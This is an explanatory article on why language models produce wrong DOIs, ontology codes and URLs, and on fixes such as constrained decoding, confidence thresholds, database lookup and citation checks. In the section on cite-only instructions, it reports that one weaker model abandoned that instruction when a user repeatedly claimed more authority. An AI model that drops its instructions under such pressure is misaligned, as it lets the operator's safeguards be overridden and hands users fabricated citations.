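People often set the temperature to zero when they want factual answers. Whether this helps with an identifier depends on how the model spreads its probabilities. Suppose an identifier ends in four arbitrary digits, which the model writes one at a time. There are three cases to compare:

- Peaked: at each position, the right digit has a probability of 0.7 and the other nine share the rest equally.
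- Flat: every digit has a probability of 0.1.
- Misleading: the first digit of a similar item's identifier has a probability of 0.6, the right digit has 0.3, and the other eight share the rest. If the model gets this digit right, the next three are as in the peaked case.

In the peaked case, sampling at temperature 1 gets all four digits right with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Squaring turns the right digit's 0.7 into 0.49, and the squares for the other nine digits total 0.01. After rescaling, the right digit has probability 0.98, so the chance of getting all four right rises to 0.98⁴, or 92%.

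| Chance of the right suffix | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaked | 24% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Flat | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Misleading | 10% | 19% | 3% | 0% |

(With a flat distribution, greedy decoding has to break ties, so the digits it writes are right for about one item in 10,000.)

In the peaked case, sampling at a temperature of 1 thus gets wrong three quarters of the answers that greedy decoding would get right. In the misleading case, lowering the temperature slightly helps because it makes the last three digits more reliable, but a very low temperature almost always produces the wrong first digit.

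Tests on other kinds of errors suggest that temperature matters little when questions are hard. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models for answers with citations in law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1, and GLM-4.7's stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures in 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. A temperature above zero gave the best accuracy in 40% of them. The answers in that study were in a supplied document, so its results are weak evidence about recall.

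A low temperature is still a reasonable default for identifiers, since variety isn't useful in a DOI. Some models are exceptions. Google recommends leaving Gemini 3's temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower settings can cause looping or worse performance.

### Allowing only registered identifiers

Constrained decoding restricts a model's output to permitted strings. At each step, software works out which tokens could continue a permitted string and sets the probability of all others to zero. The permitted strings can follow a pattern, such as the format of a DOI, or come from a list. A pattern rules out malformed DOIs but still allows invented ones, while a list of registered DOIs rules out both.

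Software usually stores such a list as a prefix tree, in which strings with the same beginning share a path. Suppose a small registry contains only the suffixes 0417, 0419, 0482 and 7730, and the right one is 7730. With greedy decoding, the process could go like this:

1. The model gives 0 a probability of 0.60 and 7 a probability of 0.30. No registered suffix starts with another digit, so the software removes the other eight and rescales these two to 0.67 and 0.33. It picks 0.
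2. After 0, the model gives 9 a probability of 0.90 and 4 only 0.05. The tree has no path starting with 09, so 4 is the only choice.
3. After 04, the tree allows 1 and 8. The model gives them 0.20 and 0.10, so the software picks 1.
4. After 041, the tree allows 7 and 9. The model gives them 0.30 and 0.10, and the result is 0417.

Without the tree, the model would have written a suffix starting with 09, which belongs to no item. The tree forces it to write a registered suffix, but that suffix belongs to a different item, and this error is harder to notice than a fabricated identifier.

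Greedy decoding may also have missed a more probable string here. Suppose that once the model has written 7, it gives each remaining digit of 7730 a probability of 0.90. Under the model's original probabilities, 7730 then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.90³, or about 0.22, while 0417 has 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.0018. The right suffix is more than 100 times as probable, but greedy decoding ruled it out by choosing 0 as the first digit. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this kind of bias and slowness as the two main problems with prefix trees. Beam search, which keeps several partial strings at once, would find 7730 here if it compared them by their original probabilities.

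The method is well established in generative retrieval, in which a model answers a search query by writing the identifiers of matching items. *GRAFT* (2026) applies it to scientific papers. The system keeps 50 candidate strings, allows only tokens that lead to a valid identifier, and returns the candidates as a ranked list. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes how to make prefix trees fast enough for AI chips and how the trees can also exclude real but unwanted items, such as old ones. In these systems, unlike with DOIs, developers train the model to connect queries with identifiers. A prefix tree can't supply that connection if the model lacks it.

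The ontology tests described earlier show that a list of valid codes might achieve little by itself. GPT-4 got 12.7% of the Gene Ontology codes right, and only 7.6% of its wrong answers were invented codes. It answered at a temperature of zero, so a prefix tree with greedy decoding would not have changed any real code it wrote. Even if the tree had replaced every invented code with the right one, GPT-4's accuracy would have risen only to about 19%.

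Results for program code are mixed too. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) used constrained decoding to stop models from writing functions and parameters that a code library doesn't have. This reduced these errors on one benchmark, but on two others the effect depended on the model. The constraint sometimes led to programs that failed their tests, partly because the model assigned too little probability to the valid alternatives.

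A tree of all DOIs would need constant updates, because an outdated tree blocks the DOIs of the newest papers. It should also include a "no identifier" option, because otherwise the model must give a registered DOI even for a paper that has none. The method works better with a short list of results from a new search. A tree of ten retrieved URLs is small and current, and a model restricted to it can't invent a URL.

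### Stopping when the digits are uncertain

Software could also monitor the probabilities as the model writes and start a search when they fall too low. The lowest probability among the arbitrary tokens is a better signal than the average over the whole string. In the invented *Lancet* DOI example, the predictable tokens would keep the average above 0.8 even though the item number is a guess.

With a threshold of 0.5, this rule would accept the four digits in the peaked case, where the lowest probability is 0.7, and start a search in the flat case, where it is 0.1. In the misleading case, the model writes the wrong first digit with a probability of 0.6, so the rule would accept a wrong identifier. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would catch that error but also send more correct identifiers to the search tool. No threshold catches an identifier that the model confidently attaches to the wrong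 item.

No published study seems to have measured how well such a threshold separates right from wrong identifiers. The nearest evidence is from the probes for wrong DOIs in Qwen2.5-32B, which reached an AUC of about 0.88 but used the model's internal state instead of its token probabilities. For hallucinations in general, *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that most of the improvement from adding candidate tokens at each step came from considering the two or three most probable instead of only the first. In an identifier, a second token almost as probable as the first could be a useful warning of an error.

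Little-known items are probably the hardest for such a rule. In a separate test with short questions, some asking for a paper's DOI, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on made-up papers and artworks than on obscure real ones. They suggest that a model has traces of the obscure items, which encourage it to guess. Many errors also remain when a model decides for itself whether to abstain. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests, but 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated.

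The rule also has practical problems. Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. If a model writes a DOI while thinking and repeats it in its answer, the digits in the answer will have a high probability because the model is copying them, so software has to check the probabilities where the DOI first appears. And because searching for a DOI is easy, it is simpler to search every time than to tune a threshold.

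### Looking up the identifier and copying it

In a lookup, the model supplies a name and a database supplies the identifier. Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, showed how much this can help. Their system uses a language model to fill a template with the names of things in a text. Ordinary software then searches ontologies for each name, takes the code from the matching entry, and checks that its prefix belongs to a permitted vocabulary.

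The researchers tested SPIRES on 100 random terms from each of three ontologies and compared it with asking the model directly for all 100 codes in one prompt. On the Gene Ontology, GPT-3.5 got 3 codes right alone and 98 with SPIRES. GPT-4 Turbo alone refused to give codes because it had no access to a database, but it got 97 right with SPIRES.

Lookup failed badly in one case. On MONDO, a disease ontology, SPIRES got 97 codes right with GPT-3.5 but only 18 with GPT-4 Turbo. The newer model sometimes changed the name before the search, for example by shortening "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage". The test otherwise made lookup easy, because the prompt contained the official names. A doctor's note may describe a sign in other words, so the system has to find the right term first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a search tool had an error rate of 0.04% on such notes in 2026,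 which suggests that newer models can do this well.

Search tools for academic papers have been less reliable, partly because the model usually writes the final reference itself. In the test with web search described earlier, Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a paper's title and first author and asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for references. 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The models left out 16.0% of the DOIs and got another 8.5% wrong.

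Rao and Callison-Burch believe the models often found the right paper and then reconstructed its details from memory instead of copying them. This is plausible, since the models did much better on famous papers, but Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the providers' interfaces don't show where each detail came from.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 and Claude a tool called clibib, which fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases. With the tool, 69.2% of GPT-5's entries were fully correct, up from 46.1%, and 70.4% of Claude's, up from 53.0%. Accuracy on DOIs rose by 7.2 percentage points. But the models still wrote the final entries, and 4.8% of the details that had been right were now wrong or missing.

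In a second version, software fetched the record and the model only had to revise its earlier entry to match. Across all three models, 78.3% of entries were fully correct, more than in the first version. But in the published procedure, the software searches by the target paper's own URL or DOI before trying its title, so it apparently started from information that a user wouldn't have. The first version is therefore a fairer test of what the tool can do.

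Developers can avoid copying errors by having software, rather than the model, write the identifier. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, connected a model to DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The model searched the database and selected a record, and software exported the reference from DBLP. In three runs with 104 deliberately vague descriptions of papers, 82.7% of the references were perfect, compared with 28.2% when the model searched the web and wrote the reference itself. None of the exported references had corrupted details, so the remaining failures must have had other causes, such as the model choosing the wrong paper or finding none.

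The same idea works inside running text. Software gives each retrieved record a short handle, such as `ref3`, the model writes the handle where it cites the record, and the software replaces it with the DOI. Choosing among ten handles takes about 3.3 bits of information, instead of the 27 or more needed to pick one DOI out of 100 million. The software can reject a handle that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when the model writes `ref3` where it should have written `ref4`.

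*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that uses tagged references because models often get DOIs wrong. After each answer, a separate program checks the citations and adds a warning if it can't verify one. In a test with 300 invented references, the assistant never produced a fabricated citation to its local collection of papers. When the researchers removed papers that the assistant needed for questions it had previously answered correctly, it abstained on about nine in ten of these questions with Qwen models and eight in ten with the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

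An instruction to cite only the supplied sources can also help, but it is weaker than a rule enforced by software. In *Paper Pilot* (2026), such an instruction eliminated fabricated citations in a test with real papers, and the two models left placeholders where no source was available. The weaker model disobeyed the instruction when a user repeatedly claimed more authority.

### Web addresses that probably never existed

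A model with web search can still give URLs that don't work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) examined about 23,000 URLs from ten systems that had answered the same 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the URLs didn't resolve, and 3.0% to 13.3% had probably never existed.

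| System | URLs | Did not resolve | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

To separate dead links from invented ones, the researchers first requested each page. If the request failed, they looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They classified the address as stale if the archive had a copy, meaning that the page once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

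The two types of failure point to different causes. About 65% of OpenAI Deep Research's dead links had an archived copy, so the system had probably found real pages through an outdated search index. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that those models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results.

The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that it never saved counts as hallucinated once the page disappears. Conversely, an invented address counts as stale if the archive saved an error page or a redirect there. An invented address can also go undetected if the website sends every unknown address to its home page. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but unsaved pages inflate them, so it is safer to treat the rates as estimates.

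Many sites also block automated requests, so the researchers didn't count a "forbidden" response as a failure. When they opened a sample of 383 addresses that had returned this response in a real browser, 99.7% led to a live page or to a working site that blocked access.

Deep research agents, which run many searches to write a long report, had a higher combined rate of invented URLs than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Gemini's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' URLs, and OpenAI's agent had one of the lowest rates in the study. The difference therefore reflects Gemini's agent more than agents in general. All ten systems date from 2024 or 2025.

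The researchers also built a checking tool, urlhealth, which classifies addresses as live, dead, probably invented or unclear. They gave it to three models and asked them 435 questions. The models could replace bad addresses and check again.

| Addresses that did not resolve | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

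The true rates with the tool are probably somewhat higher, because it couldn't classify 10 to 20% of the addresses. The researchers used a browser to open a sample of unclear addresses from an earlier test, and 11% were dead. If the same share applies here, roughly 1.5 to 3% of each model's addresses didn't work. The figures without the tool seem to include every page in the search results, not only those the model chose to cite, so some of the improvement may come from citing fewer pages.

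A model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In the end, 7.5% of its addresses still didn't work.

### What a check can establish

Each kind of check finds some errors and misses others:

| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier has the right format | Malformed identifiers | Well-formed inventions |
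| The identifier resolves | Most fabricated identifiers | Misassigned identifiers |
| The record matches the reference | Misassigned identifiers | Real sources that don't support the claim |
| The source supports the claim | Unsupported claims | Errors in the source itself |

A working link can make a false reference more convincing. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In four of the citations, the main fault was a valid identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper.

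The problem also affects references to real papers. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 12.0% of the responses gave the title of a real paper without any identifier that led to it. One model gave the exact title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. This reference would have passed either a search for the title alone or a test of whether the number exists. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) therefore checks first that a reference exists and then that its details match the record.

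The comparison has to cover the identifier itself, because a reference with the right author, journal and year can still have a wrong DOI. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that checking those three details is enough to tell when a model has described a different paper. But only 14 of the 1,372 incorrect entries they counted were clear cases of this, while 895 had just one or two wrong details.

Strict matching can also reject correct references, because a preprint and its published version may have different DOIs. In a sample of 76 DOIs that hadn't matched automatically, an AI judge classified 29 as belonging to a different paper, but a human checker recognized them as other versions of the right paper.

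Even a perfect reference may not support the sentence that cites it. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues checked both the references and the claims attached to them. On research questions, web search greatly reduced errors in the references, but many claims still lacked support:

| Research questions | Faulty reference | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
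| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The questions were deliberately hard, and partial support counted as a failure, so these rates are higher than most users would see. The models made unsupported claims partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which they couldn't open from the search results.

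Automatic checks are also less reliable for claims than for references. The judging system in *HalluHard* agreed with human checkers on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of claims. The human checkers had to understand the papers first, and needed around ten hours for just over 120 claims.
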